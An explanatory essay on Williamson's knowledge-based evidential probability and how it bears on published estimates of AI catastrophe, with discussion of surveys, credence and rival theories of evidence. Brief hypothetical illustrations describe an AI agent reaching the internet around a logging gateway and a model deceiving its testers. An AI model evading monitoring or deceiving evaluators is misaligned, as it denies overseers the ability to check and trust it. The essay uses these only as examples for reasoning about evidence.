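# The probability of AI catastrophe on what one knows: Williamson's evidential probability and its initial distribution

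## The probability of a hypothesis on what someone knows

Evidential probability is the probability of a hypothesis on someone's evidence, as distinct from how likely that person feels it is. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. To find the probability of a hypothesis for someone, he starts with an initial probability distribution, which is prior to all investigation and meant to be objective, and conditions it on everything the person knows. His view applies to hypotheses in general, but it bears directly on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or some comparable catastrophe. AI researchers now often publish estimates of this probability, informally called p(doom).

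### What the published figures are about

A much-quoted figure of 5% comes from AI researchers. Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them were asked how probable it was that further progress in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

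The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record at forecasting). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures from the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The round defined a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gave 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

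In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI might kill everyone, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so Shendruk's version shortens the period by six years, although Hubinger had not changed his estimate.

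The figures of 5%, up to 10% and more than 10% are probabilities of different hypotheses, so they don't show that the experts roughly agree. Extinction by 2036 entails extinction at some time, which entails the outcome in the survey, extinction or permanent disempowerment. If one hypothesis entails another, the first can't be more probable than the second. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, relies on this rule in its *FAQ*. About a quarter of respondents were asked about the outcome within a hundred years, and anyone who gives that 5% should presumably give at least 5% to the outcome with no end date. By the same reasoning, Hubinger is committed to giving the survey's outcome more than 10%, while a researcher who answered 5% to the survey can give Hubinger's hypothesis at most 5%, and perhaps far less.

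Neither LEAP's hypothesis nor the survey's entails the other. A billion deaths followed by a recovery would satisfy LEAP's but not the survey's, while a permanent loss of human power without bloodshed would satisfy the survey's but not LEAP's. Another question in the same LEAP round shows how much the definition matters. It was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, which many people would call an AI disaster. The median expert gave that a probability of 62%.

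"Doom" is looser than any of these. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Scribner lists figures of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread is disagreement about the future, but some may arise because people mean different things by "doom", and we can't tell from the list how much.

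People lose track of an estimate's conditions as easily as its dates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records two high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. To turn that 70% into an unconditional probability of extinction, one also needs to know how likely the condition is and how high the risk is if it fails. Someone who accepts the 70%, gives the condition a 50% chance of holding and puts the risk at 10% otherwise gets 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

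The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids this problem in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) by stating at the outset that he means only extinction by AI. He can then calculate that if mathematicians cut the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. For a catastrophe at LEAP's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, the same cut would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

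Some surveys yield no probability at all, though people quote them as if they did. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes asking over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes from the answers that it is mostly not existential risk. Neither result conflicts with a median of 5%, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and worry more about something more immediate, or put it at 1% and still want a slowdown.

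### Chance, credence and evidential probability

The word "probability" can mean several things. Suppose Ana knows that a box held a fair die and a loaded one that lands six half the time, and that somebody tossed a fair coin to choose between them. The coin selected the loaded die, though Ana doesn't know this. The *chance* of a six on the next throw is therefore 1/2. Chance is objective physical probability, which doesn't depend on what anybody knows or believes. Ana feels lucky, and would bet on a six at odds that make sense only for someone who is 90% sure. That 90% is her *credence*, her own degree of belief. The *evidential probability* of a six for Ana is its probability on what she knows. Given the coin toss, each die is equally likely, so this probability is (1/2 × 1/6) + (1/2 × 1/2), or 1/3.

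When Ana finds out which die it is, her evidential probability rises to 1/2, but the chance stays the same. Her credence may change in any way or not at all, since people do not always respond to evidence as they should. Ben, who loaded the die and watched the toss, had an evidential probability of 1/2 all along. The chance of a six on that throw is the same for both of them, but their evidential probabilities can differ without either of them making a mistake.

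Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe as one might measure the bias of a die, and there may be no definite chance to measure. The probabilities people publish look much more like credences. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and Hinton, in a CNN interview that Scribner quotes, said of people who offer such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Gowers writes that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried he *ought* to be. Introspection would tell him only how worried he is. His question is about what the evidence supports, and an evidential probability is the kind of probability that could answer it.

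A published number need not even be a credence. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Kauk warns that model outputs are not beliefs and that the answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls. If so, the models' agreement adds very little evidence beyond those polls.

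A researcher's figure also may not reflect special knowledge. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as a sign that worried researchers did not skew the result, but it also weakens the case that the 5% came from long study of the question. AI Impacts recommends treating such answers as rough estimates.

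### The formula

Write *h* for the hypothesis, *S* for the person and *t* for the time. Let *K* be the conjunction of everything *S* knows at *t* (one enormous sentence, joined up with "and"), and let *P* be the initial distribution. Then:

**probability of *h* for *S* at *t* = *P*(*h* given *K*) = *P*(*h* and *K*) / *P*(*K*)**

The second step is the usual definition of conditional probability, and philosophers and statisticians call the move from *P*(*h*) to *P*(*h* given *K*) conditioning. *P* spreads one unit of probability over all the ways the world might be. Conditioning removes every way that is incompatible with what *S* knows, then scales up the probability of the rest until it adds up to one again. The probability of *h* given *K* is the share of this rescaled probability that falls on ways the world might be in which *h* is true.

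The probability then depends on what *K* includes. Knowledge requires truth, so nobody knows that a model passed a test it failed. It requires belief, so a finding in a report that *S* has never opened or heard of is not part of *S*'s knowledge. It also requires a belief that is not true merely by luck, so someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock does not know what time it is.

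So *K* contains no falsehoods, but it can still mislead. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson describes a woman skilfully framed for a crime. The police have true evidence about where the fingerprints are and what the witnesses said, and on that evidence it is highly probable that she did it, though she is innocent. Similarly, 2% could be the right probability of an AI catastrophe on everything a person knows, and the catastrophe could still happen without showing that the 2% was wrong.

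The time also matters a good deal for AI. Nobody who answered the researchers' survey in October 2023 knew anything about the systems of 2026, so even a flawless answer would be a probability on knowledge that is now three years old. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Their round closed on 10 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not settle LEAP's question, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was plainly relevant, and no forecaster on the panel could have had it in *K* two days earlier.

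### Why the whole of *K* matters

Two pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis need not support it more strongly together than one does alone, so evidence does not always add up like weights on a balance, as the common talk of "weighing" it suggests. Williamson gives a small example. Someone picks a number at random from 1 to 100, each equally likely. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the number is odd. Before any evidence comes in, its probability is 50/100, or 1/2.

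A completely reliable device now provides a first piece of evidence, *e*₁, that the number is either 50 or an odd number from 1 to 49. That leaves 26 possibilities, 25 of them odd, so *P*(*h* given *e*₁) is 25/100 divided by 26/100, which is 25/26, or about 96%. If the evidence is instead *e*₂, that the number is either 50 or an odd number from 51 to 99, there are again 26 possibilities, 25 of them odd, and *P*(*h* given *e*₂) is also 25/26.

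Each piece alone is excellent evidence for *h*, the hypothesis that the number is odd. But the only number on both lists is 50, which is even, so the two pieces together reduce the probability of *h* to 0. Weights on a balance don't combine this way, because two weights in the same pan push it down more than either would alone.

Something similar could easily happen with evidence about an AI system. Suppose that a company lets an AI agent reach the internet only through a gateway that logs all traffic. The log for Tuesday is empty, as one would expect if the agent kept to the rules and had nothing to look up. The agent also delivered Tuesday's exchange rates when a user requested them, as one would expect of a well-behaved agent, which would fetch them through the gateway. An engineer who knows only one of these facts has no cause for alarm, but one who knows both, and knows that the log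 is accurate, has good reason to think that the agent reached the internet some other way. A reviewer who scored the two facts separately and added up the scores would count both in the agent's favour.

For this reason, *K* has to include everything the person knows, even facts that are inconvenient or seem irrelevant. A list of considerations for and against catastrophe, each assessed separately, does not determine a probability, however long it is.

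### Where the view comes from

Williamson set out the view in two papers, "Knowledge as Evidence" (1997) and "Conditionalizing on Knowledge" (1998), and then in the book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), where it is part of a larger programme called knowledge-first epistemology. Many twentieth-century philosophers had tried to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions, such as truth and justification. Williamson gave up trying to define it and used it to explain other things, including evidence.

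Some of the motivation came from Williamson's work in the 1980s on what it is for two things to be indiscriminable, which he recalls in *Where Did It Come From?* (2022). Two rods, for instance, may be too close in length to tell apart by eye. To discriminate them is to come to *know* that they differ. Rational belief isn't enough, because a person can rationally but wrongly believe that two equal rods differ, and nobody can discriminate rods of the same length. So the body of information has to contain only truths, as *K* does. At a conference in 1990, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett told Williamson that he had philosophised all his career without the concept of knowledge, and advised him to do the same. Williamson immediately thought that this was Bennett's big mistake.

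Williamson traces his general approach to an Oxford tradition going back to John Cook Wilson, who held the university's chair of logic from 1889 to 1915 and also refused to define knowledge. Cook Wilson, however, thought that people who know something always know that they know it, which Williamson denies. The later handbook chapter with *E* and *K* in its title still equates evidence with knowledge and mostly answers objections.

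### What someone assessing a figure has to do

The formula leaves a good deal of work to whoever wants a number for AI catastrophe, or wants to judge somebody else's. In order:

1. Fix the hypothesis: which outcome, by what date, and on what conditions, if any.
2. Name the person and the date, and find out whether the speaker is offering a credence or a claim about what the evidence supports.
3. Work out what that person knows about AI systems, as opposed to what they expect, assume or have heard. This includes deciding whether statistics about past behaviour can give anyone knowledge of a particular outcome.
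4. Check whether newer information has undermined any of that knowledge, and allow for the fact that people cannot always tell what they know.
5. Supply the initial distribution, or as much of it as bears on the case: how probable the hypothesis is before any of the evidence, and how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Williamson gives no recipe for this.
6. Condition on all of the knowledge together, and state the result along with the hypothesis, the date and whatever the fifth step had to assume.

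## How evidential probability differs from a personal degree of belief

Williamson argues that evidential probability cannot be defined as either the credence people actually have or the credence an ideally rational agent would have. Some philosophers define it in one of these ways. If either definition worked, it would matter less whether a p(doom) of 5% is a credence or a claim about the evidence.

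### Credence and betting

The traditional definition of credence, from a 1926 essay by Frank Ramsey, is based on the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If Maya would buy the ticket for anything under £30 and sell it for anything over £30, her credence in rain is 30%. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, treats this as a rough guide at best, since someone who refuses all bets on religious grounds may still be highly confident that people who bet go to hell.

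Extinction is especially hard to bet on because nobody would be left to collect. A pessimist could instead take £50 now and promise to repay £100 in ten years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, someone whose credence in extinction by then is 50% would expect to break even. But a person who expects the world to end soon may also want money to spend now, so their willingness to take the deal isn't a reliable measure of their credence.

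Williamson also doubts that people have precise credences for bets to reveal. A long series of strange bets might create a pattern of answers that wasn't in the person's mind beforehand. One would at least want to check whether the order of the bets changes the answers. Credences are also hard to reason with. Someone who believes "A or B" and then learns "not A" can conclude B, but someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% can conclude only that the probability of B is between 60% and 80%. If these doubts are right, a survey that asks researchers for a percentage may get numbers that many of them made up on the spot.

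Even if people have precise credences, these can't be evidential probabilities, because people can be confident of things their evidence makes improbable. A Holocaust denier may be consistent and completely certain, but Williamson points out that the denial is not very probable even on the denier's own evidence. A whole community's credences can't be evidential probabilities either, since everyone in it could be irrational in the same way. Suppose all AI researchers knew of test results that made catastrophe likely, but wishful thinking left them all certain that it would not happen. Their credence in catastrophe would be 0, but its probability on what they knew would still be high. Eder disputes much else in Williamson's argument but regards this part as uncontroversial (*Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, 2019).

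Old evidence gives another reason to distinguish confidence from support. Suppose a researcher has known for a year that an AI model deceived its testers. She is already certain of it, so conditioning her present credences on it changes nothing, and by that measure the deception isn't evidence for anything. Yet it bears on how far one can trust the model. Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, discusses this "problem of old evidence" and argues that Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, need one kind of probability for making decisions and another for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Williamson's initial distribution is of the second kind. It doesn't already include the deception, so conditioning on the deception can still raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis.

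### The argument against ideal agents

Many Bayesians would accept all this and say that evidential probability is the credence an *ideal* agent would have, if that agent had our evidence. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that there could be no such agent. The argument is brief, and Eder reconstructs it in detail. With an invented figure of 95% to make it easier to follow, it goes like this:

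1. Take a logical truth, *a*, that is too complicated for anyone to have worked through. It might be a formula thousands of pages long that comes out true whatever the world is like.
2. Let *b* be the proposition that nobody has a high credence in *a*. Given what we know about human limitations, *b* is very probable on our evidence, say 95%.
3. Since *a* can't be false, "*a* and *b*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as *b*. So it also has a probability of 95%.
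4. If evidential probability is the credence of an ideal agent with our evidence, that agent has a credence of 95% in "*a* and *b*".
5. But being confident of "*a* and *b*" means being confident that *a* is true and that nobody is confident of it. This is close to thinking "It's raining, but I don't believe it", the kind of thought known as Moore's paradox. An ideal agent would be aware of its own confidence in *a*, and would therefore give *b* a low credence.
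6. The agent would thus have both a high and a low credence in "*a* and *b*", which is impossible. So no ideal agent can have our evidence.

An ideal agent would have evidence about its own state of mind that we lack, namely that somebody is confident of *a*. One could reply that evidential probability exists only for bodies of evidence that an ideal agent could have, but Williamson thinks this would make the notion nearly pointless, because we want to know how probable things are on *our* evidence.

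The example is contrived, but the difficulty might well extend to AI. An agent that knew itself to be a perfect reasoner would know that perfect reasoners exist, which is relevant to how capable, and so how dangerous, an artificial mind could become. For that reason alone, the agent's credence in an AI catastrophe could differ from the probability of catastrophe on our evidence.

### Eder's doubts and replacements

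Eder questions whether "nobody" can mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means "no human being", then *b* is probable on our evidence, but a non-human ideal agent can be confident both of *a* and that no human is confident of *a*. If "nobody" covers ideal agents too, such an agent can't be confident of "*a* and *b*", but it is less clear that *b* is probable on our evidence, because ideal agents are certain of every logical truth and facts about human ignorance don't show otherwise. Williamson has a fairly good answer, which is that our evidence makes it very probable that no ideal agents exist. Eder has some sympathy with this answer but thinks it needs an argument.

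Her other doubt is about step 5. Philosophers can give the ideal agents they invent any abilities they like, so they could imagine one that knows all of logic and mathematics but is not aware of its own credences. It could be certain of *a* and still 95% confident that nobody is certain of it. The drawback, as Eder says, is that this agent is ideal only in logic and mathematics. The change also looks ad hoc, since the reason for removing the agent's self-awareness is that we already think *b* is probable on our evidence.

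Eder prefers to define evidential probability without ideal agents, by the credences one *ought* to have. On this definition, the probability of a hypothesis on someone's evidence is 5% exactly when it ought to be the case that, if this is their total evidence, their credence is 5%. "Ought" here describes how things would ideally be. It doesn't imply that the person can manage it, just as we can call someone with paranoid delusions irrational without implying that they could do better.

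Williamson's argument then has a different conclusion, that one ought not to have our evidence. This follows if one ought to be 95% confident of "*a* and *b*" on our evidence and ought never to be confident of a proposition like that. Eder thinks a Bayesian can accept this conclusion, because ideally we would be confident of *a*, and our evidence would then be different. But the definition now has to exclude any evidence that one ought not to have. Otherwise, by the standard logic of "ought", it gives every proposition every probability at once on that evidence. So if Williamson's premises hold, the definition assigns no probabilities on the evidence we actually have, whether the hypothesis is about logic, rain or AI. Eder admits it is unclear what someone with such evidence should do, and suggests that further rules for non-ideal situations might help.

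A Bayesian can avoid that consequence by denying that *b* is probable on our evidence. This saves the definition, but the denial is hard to believe, because we seem to have excellent evidence that nobody has worked through the formula.

Eder's remaining option connects evidential probability to credence by a norm, without defining one as the other. One ought not to have a credence that differs from the evidential probability, but one may have no credence at all. This option assumes the least by far, and Williamson could accept it too, although it won't satisfy a Bayesian who wants a definition. It also suits forecasting about AI. A researcher who can't tell what the evidence supports may leave the survey question blank, but ought not to write 5% if the evidence supports 20%.

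In *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, Climenhaga rejects definitions of epistemic probability in terms of what someone does, would or should believe. He argues that all of these definitions give wrong results in some cases of old evidence.

### Credence as a belief about evidential probability

One can also explain credence in terms of evidential probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that a 5% credence in catastrophe is an ordinary belief whose content is that catastrophe is 5% likely, where "likely" refers to evidential probability. On the traditional view, the content is that catastrophe will happen, and the 5% measures how strongly one believes it.

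The view that a credence is a belief about probability gets some of its support from ordinary speech. A person who asserts that rain is very likely asserts it no more strongly than a person who asserts that rain is unlikely. They assert different things, and we normally believe what we assert. The view gives a simple explanation of why credences ought to obey the laws of probability. For example, it is irrational to think rain likelier than "rain or snow" because rain can't be likelier. The view also explains why people often can't say exactly how confident they are. The Sherlock Holmes stories make Holmes tall without giving him a precise height, and in the same way someone can believe that the risk from AI is substantial without having a number in mind.

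One objection is that people have different evidence. If one person is 75% confident of rain and another 25%, they seem to disagree, but they don't contradict each other if each has a belief about their own evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that a belief's truth can depend on something the belief isn't about. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and only one of them is right, though neither has any thoughts about time zones. The truth of a belief about likelihood depends on evidence in a similar way, except that the relevant evidence belongs to whoever is assessing the belief. I should judge "rain is 75% likely" true if and only if the probability of rain on my own present evidence is 75%, no matter who said it or when. By that standard the two beliefs can't both be true.

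In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) considers a harder objection. Amy knows her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she hasn't done the calculation. Her evidence settles whether it has arrived, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Still, it is sensible for her to bet as though it were 50%. Her credence therefore seems to be 50%, although she doesn't believe the evidential probability is 50%. Lennertz answers that she merely *accepts* 50%, meaning that she relies on it for a practical purpose without thinking it true. Similarly, a diner who keeps calculating the tip as $45 or $55 may settle on $50, knowing it isn't the right answer.

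Some published figures for AI catastrophe may be personal degrees of belief rather than evidential probabilities. A researcher might say 50% because they think the evidence, properly understood, makes catastrophe either almost certain or very unlikely, but can't tell which. Anyone who took the figure to mean that the evidence is evenly balanced would misunderstand the researcher.

### Credence as knowledge

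In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss agrees that one can believe that snow is likely, but holds that this is simply having a high credence in snow, not a belief about evidence or objective chance. She then argues that such a credence can itself be knowledge. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane 2019) describes an example she uses to argue for this, in which the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet the organisers can't sue Elwood, an arbitrarily picked member of the audience. Moss's explanation is that a 60% credence that he climbed the fence is justified but isn't knowledge, because the organisers can't rule out that he is an exception.

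If that is right, anyone assessing someone's 5% p(doom) would need to ask both whether the credence is reasonable and whether they *know* that catastrophe is 5% likely.

MacFarlane sees two problems. One arises because knowledge requires truth. Suppose Nina has tossed a fair coin and not yet looked at it. On Moss's view, she can know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. When she looks, she will become certain of heads or certain of tails, and will seem to know that it is not 50% likely to have landed heads. The two beliefs contradict each other, so they can't both be knowledge. If Nina credits herself with knowledge now, she has to expect that looking at the coin will lead her into error. MacFarlane admits that his own theory, on which Buchanan and Dogramaci build, faces a similar worry. But he can reply that the later belief will be true relative to the information Nina has by then,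 which Moss can't say because she rejects relative truth.

The other problem is about luck. Many philosophers think that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Crito believes that his lottery ticket probably lost, but it could easily have won. If we describe that possibility as "the case where it won", it isn't a case where the ticket probably lost, so his belief seems to fail this condition. Moss replies that whether it fails depends on how we describe the possibility. MacFarlane thinks that this reply concedes too much, since Crito can vividly imagine winning and still know that he probably lost. He suggests that Moss look for another way to exclude lucky credences.

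Williamson's definition avoids the trouble with Nina because it makes probability relative to a person and a time. Heads was 50% likely on what Nina knew before she looked, and that is still true after she looks.

### One person says 5%, another says 50%

Suppose Carla says that the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 5%, and Dev says it is 50%. They agree on what counts as extinction and as AI. Whether their claims conflict depends on what they mean by "probability".

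If they are reporting credences, they don't contradict each other any more than two people of different heights do when they report their own heights. Their attitudes do differ, and they would take opposite sides of a bet at odds of 25%. But Carla's report can be true even if her credence is foolish. It is false only if she is wrong about her own mind, for example if she would really bet like someone whose credence is 20%.

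If each is stating the evidential probability on their own knowledge, both can again be right, but now for a reason that bears on AI. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) uses models in which all possibilities start out equally probable, so the probability of a hypothesis is the proportion of the remaining possibilities in which it is true. Suppose Carla's knowledge leaves forty possibilities open, with extinction in two of them. The probability for her is 2/40, or 5%. Dev knows everything Carla knows, and has also seen unpublished test results that rule out thirty-six of the possibilities in which humanity survives. That leaves four possibilities, two of which end in extinction, so the probability for him is 50%.

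Either of them could also be mistaken. If Dev had never seen those results and said 50% out of gloom, he would be wrong, because the probability on what he knew would be 5%. If they knew exactly the same things but gave different probabilities, at most one could be right, provided there is only one correct initial distribution.

On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, Carla and Dev do contradict each other. Carla, who hasn't seen the test results, should judge Dev's 50% false, though she can allow that it may be reasonable on his evidence. Dev should judge her 5% false. If he shows her the results, she should agree with him and count her earlier belief as false too, even though it was rational at the time. This fits how people argue about p(doom), since they rarely treat another person's figure as just a report of that person's mood. But it makes the answer to "Is Dev's figure true?" depend on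 the evidence of whoever asks. Whether Dev reasoned well still depends on what he knew.

On Moss's view they contradict each other as well, and at most one of them has knowledge. Carla can't say "Dev knows that it's 50% likely, but I think it's 5%", because saying that he knows it commits her to accepting it. If she thinks that his access to the test results lets him know the risk, she has to give up her 5%.

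### What a survey median estimates

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. If the answers were credences, this figure estimates the median credence among AI researchers, and it does so equally well whether or not they reasoned carefully.

If the answers were evidential probabilities, it is much less clear what quantity their median estimates. Each researcher knew different things, so they were not all trying to state the same probability. Combining their answers also doesn't combine their knowledge. The average of Carla's 5% and Dev's 50% is 27.5%, but the probability on everything the two know together is 50%, because Dev already knows everything Carla does.

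Medians may not even form a consistent set of probabilities. Suppose three researchers consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen: extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe. Each gives 90% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the others. The median for every outcome is then 5%, so the three medians add up to 15% instead of 100%, and no body of evidence could make all three correct.

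The survey's median might still be close to the probability that the researchers' knowledge supported, if they knew roughly the same relevant facts and about as many of them answered too high as too low. But their answers varied widely. Unless many of them understood the question differently, either they knew very different things or many misjudged what their knowledge supported.

Someone else can still use the median as evidence. Anyone who has read the survey can know that the middle answer was 5%, and that fact becomes part of *K*, along with everything else they know. How much it should change their view depends on how much more likely researchers would be to give such answers if no catastrophe were coming than if one were.

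## Deciding what counts as evidence: the thesis that evidence is knowledge

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows, a thesis he abbreviates as E=K. It matters whether he is right, because someone who counts too much or too little as evidence can get the probability wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Counting too much excludes possibilities that are still open, and counting too little leaves out things that bear on the question.

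### What people use evidence for

Williamson argues for E=K from three things people do with evidence. They use it to rule out hypotheses, as when one woman with varicose veins refutes the hypothesis that only men get them. They look for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, as palaeontologists do with fossils. They also ask how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence.

All three uses require evidence to consist of propositions, which are true or false and which one can express with a "that" clause. The proposition that a knife has blood on it can be inconsistent with a hypothesis, but the knife itself can't be. Similarly, one can explain why the knife is bloody or how it got into the suspect's kitchen, not the knife itself. In *P*(*h* given *e*), *e* must be something that can have a probability, which a knife can't.

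Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, points out that evidence can be propositional even when it is hard to put into words. A witness may be unable to describe the face she saw, but the man either looked the way she remembers or he didn't. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, gives a harder example. When Kelly has a headache, the headache itself seems to justify his belief that he has one, and a headache isn't a proposition. Williamson would say that an experience can give a person evidence without being evidence. The headache enables Kelly to know that he has a headache, and this known proposition is his evidence. The dispute matters little for calculating a probability, because only propositions can go into the formula.

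Evidence must also be true, Williamson argues, or it would rule out truths. If a driver's evidence included the falsehood that the tank is full, it would rule out the truth that the tank is half empty. False evidence could even contradict itself, leaving no possibilities to condition on. When somebody seems to have false evidence, a related truth can usually serve as the evidence instead. A thermometer may give us evidence that the room is about 20 degrees, rather than exactly 20. If a witness gives Mr Brown an alibi by lying that he spent the night with her, the court's evidence is that she testified to this, not that it happened.

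Finally, the person must have the evidence. A fingerprint that nobody has found doesn't help a detective. Williamson says that having a truth, in the relevant sense, means knowing it. This step needs more support than the others, because one could agree that evidence must be accessible and still think that justified true belief provides enough access.

### From having a truth to knowing it

Williamson supports the thesis that evidence is knowledge mainly with an example from *Knowledge and Its Limits*, which Hughes examines closely in *Consistency and Evidence*. Someone watches a film of a person drawing balls from a bag and replacing each one before the next draw. Every ball so far has been red. The viewer infers that the next ball, which the film has yet to show, was red too. The belief is justified and true, but Williamson stipulates that it isn't knowledge. It seems natural to say that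 the viewer's evidence is consistent with the next ball having been black, but not with the first having been black. So the evidence doesn't include the proposition that the next ball was red, although the viewer justifiably and truly believes it. According to Williamson, the obvious explanation is that the viewer doesn't know it.

Hughes alters the story so that the viewer does see the next draw. Just before it, someone secretly swaps the bag for one containing hundreds of black balls disguised as red and one real red ball. By luck, the real red ball comes out. The viewer has a justified true belief that it was red but doesn't know it, since a disguised ball would have produced the same belief. Hughes finds it natural to say that the viewer's evidence is *inconsistent* with the ball having been black. If so, the evidence includes something the viewer doesn't know, and Williamson's own method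 counts against his thesis.

Hughes accepts that E=K could still be the best theory overall. His intuition seems less firm to me once one takes the swap seriously.

A viewer who later learned about the swap would hardly insist that the film had ruled out a black ball. The film showed a ball that looked red, and almost every ball in the bag looked red but was black.

Hughes also reports a worry about the original story. If people can gain knowledge by induction, a viewer who has seen enough red balls should be able to know that the next one was red. On E=K, that proposition would then be part of the viewer's evidence, so the evidence would be inconsistent with a black ball. Williamson can reply that this viewer hasn't seen enough draws. But he would then have to explain how many would be enough, and why the evidence still seems consistent with a black ball after a very long run of red ones.

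*Evidence and Inference* gives a different argument for E=K. It defines evidence as whatever allows us to extend our knowledge by inference. This leads to E=K if we can do so only by reasoning from things we already know. There are apparent exceptions. For example, a host with 60 chairs who miscounts 42 guests as 41 still seems to learn by inference that there are enough chairs. But the host also knows that there are about 40 guests, and that is enough to support the conclusion.

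### Rival accounts of evidence

Gage (2018), in *Can Experience Fulfill the Many Roles of Evidence?*, holds that evidence consists of experiences called "seemings", which have propositional content but can be mistaken. Someone who hallucinates a tree could then have the same evidence as someone who sees one, which fits the view that both are equally reasonable to believe that there is a tree. Kelly objects that such accounts make evidence private. E=K implies that jurors who all know that the defendant's fingerprints were on the weapon share a piece of evidence and can discuss what it shows. If evidence consists of experiences, each juror has only their own, which at best resemble the others'.

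Another rival view, common among Bayesians, is that a person's evidence is whatever they are certain of. This fits the mathematics, because conditioning on a proposition gives it a probability of 1. But people are sometimes certain of falsehoods, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) notes, a hypothesis that conflicts with what someone is certain of may still be true. On this view, a dogmatist could also gain evidence just by becoming more dogmatic.

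One could instead count justified beliefs as evidence, including false ones. Christopher Cloos argues that evidence can include falsehoods, since inquirers can agree that a proposition is relevant to their inquiry whether or not it is true. This makes it easier for opponents to agree on what the evidence is, but it brings back the problem of evidence that rules out truths. Williamson also warns that if anything less than knowledge is enough, there could be a chain reaction in which conclusions become evidence for further conclusions. Suppose a conclusion counts as evidence once it is 95% probable, and someone draws fourteen conclusions in a row, each 95% probable given that all the earlier ones are true. The person would then treat all fourteen as settled, even though the probability that they are all true is only 0.95^14, or about 49%.

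Other philosophers count as evidence only what a person hasn't inferred. Kelly's examples include Rudolf Carnap, who described evidence as observational knowledge, and Ram Neta, for whom it consists of the facts one is in a position to know without inference. Such accounts keep data separate from the conclusions people draw from them, but Kelly points out that they exclude some of the clearest evidence. Scientists have to compare temperatures at different times to infer that the oceans have grown warmer, and forensic scientists have to infer from laboratory analysis that the DNA on a weapon is the defendant's. Both facts can rule out hypotheses, call for explanation and raise probabilities as well as an observation can, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't count.

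Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that a change in someone's interests can change both what they know and what their evidence is. If he is right, two people with the same information might have different evidence about a danger because only one of them has to decide what to do about it.

### The deceived perceiver

The best-known objection to E=K compares a good case with a bad one. In the good case, a woman sees a bloody knife and so knows that it is there. In the bad case, there is no bloody knife, but a demon gives her an experience that she can't tell apart from the real thing, and she forms the same belief. On E=K, she has more evidence in the good case, since nobody can know a falsehood. Kelly can accept that. He objects that E=K seems to leave her with no evidence for her belief in the bad case, though the belief isn't simply unreasonable, as it would be if she had adopted it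 on a whim.

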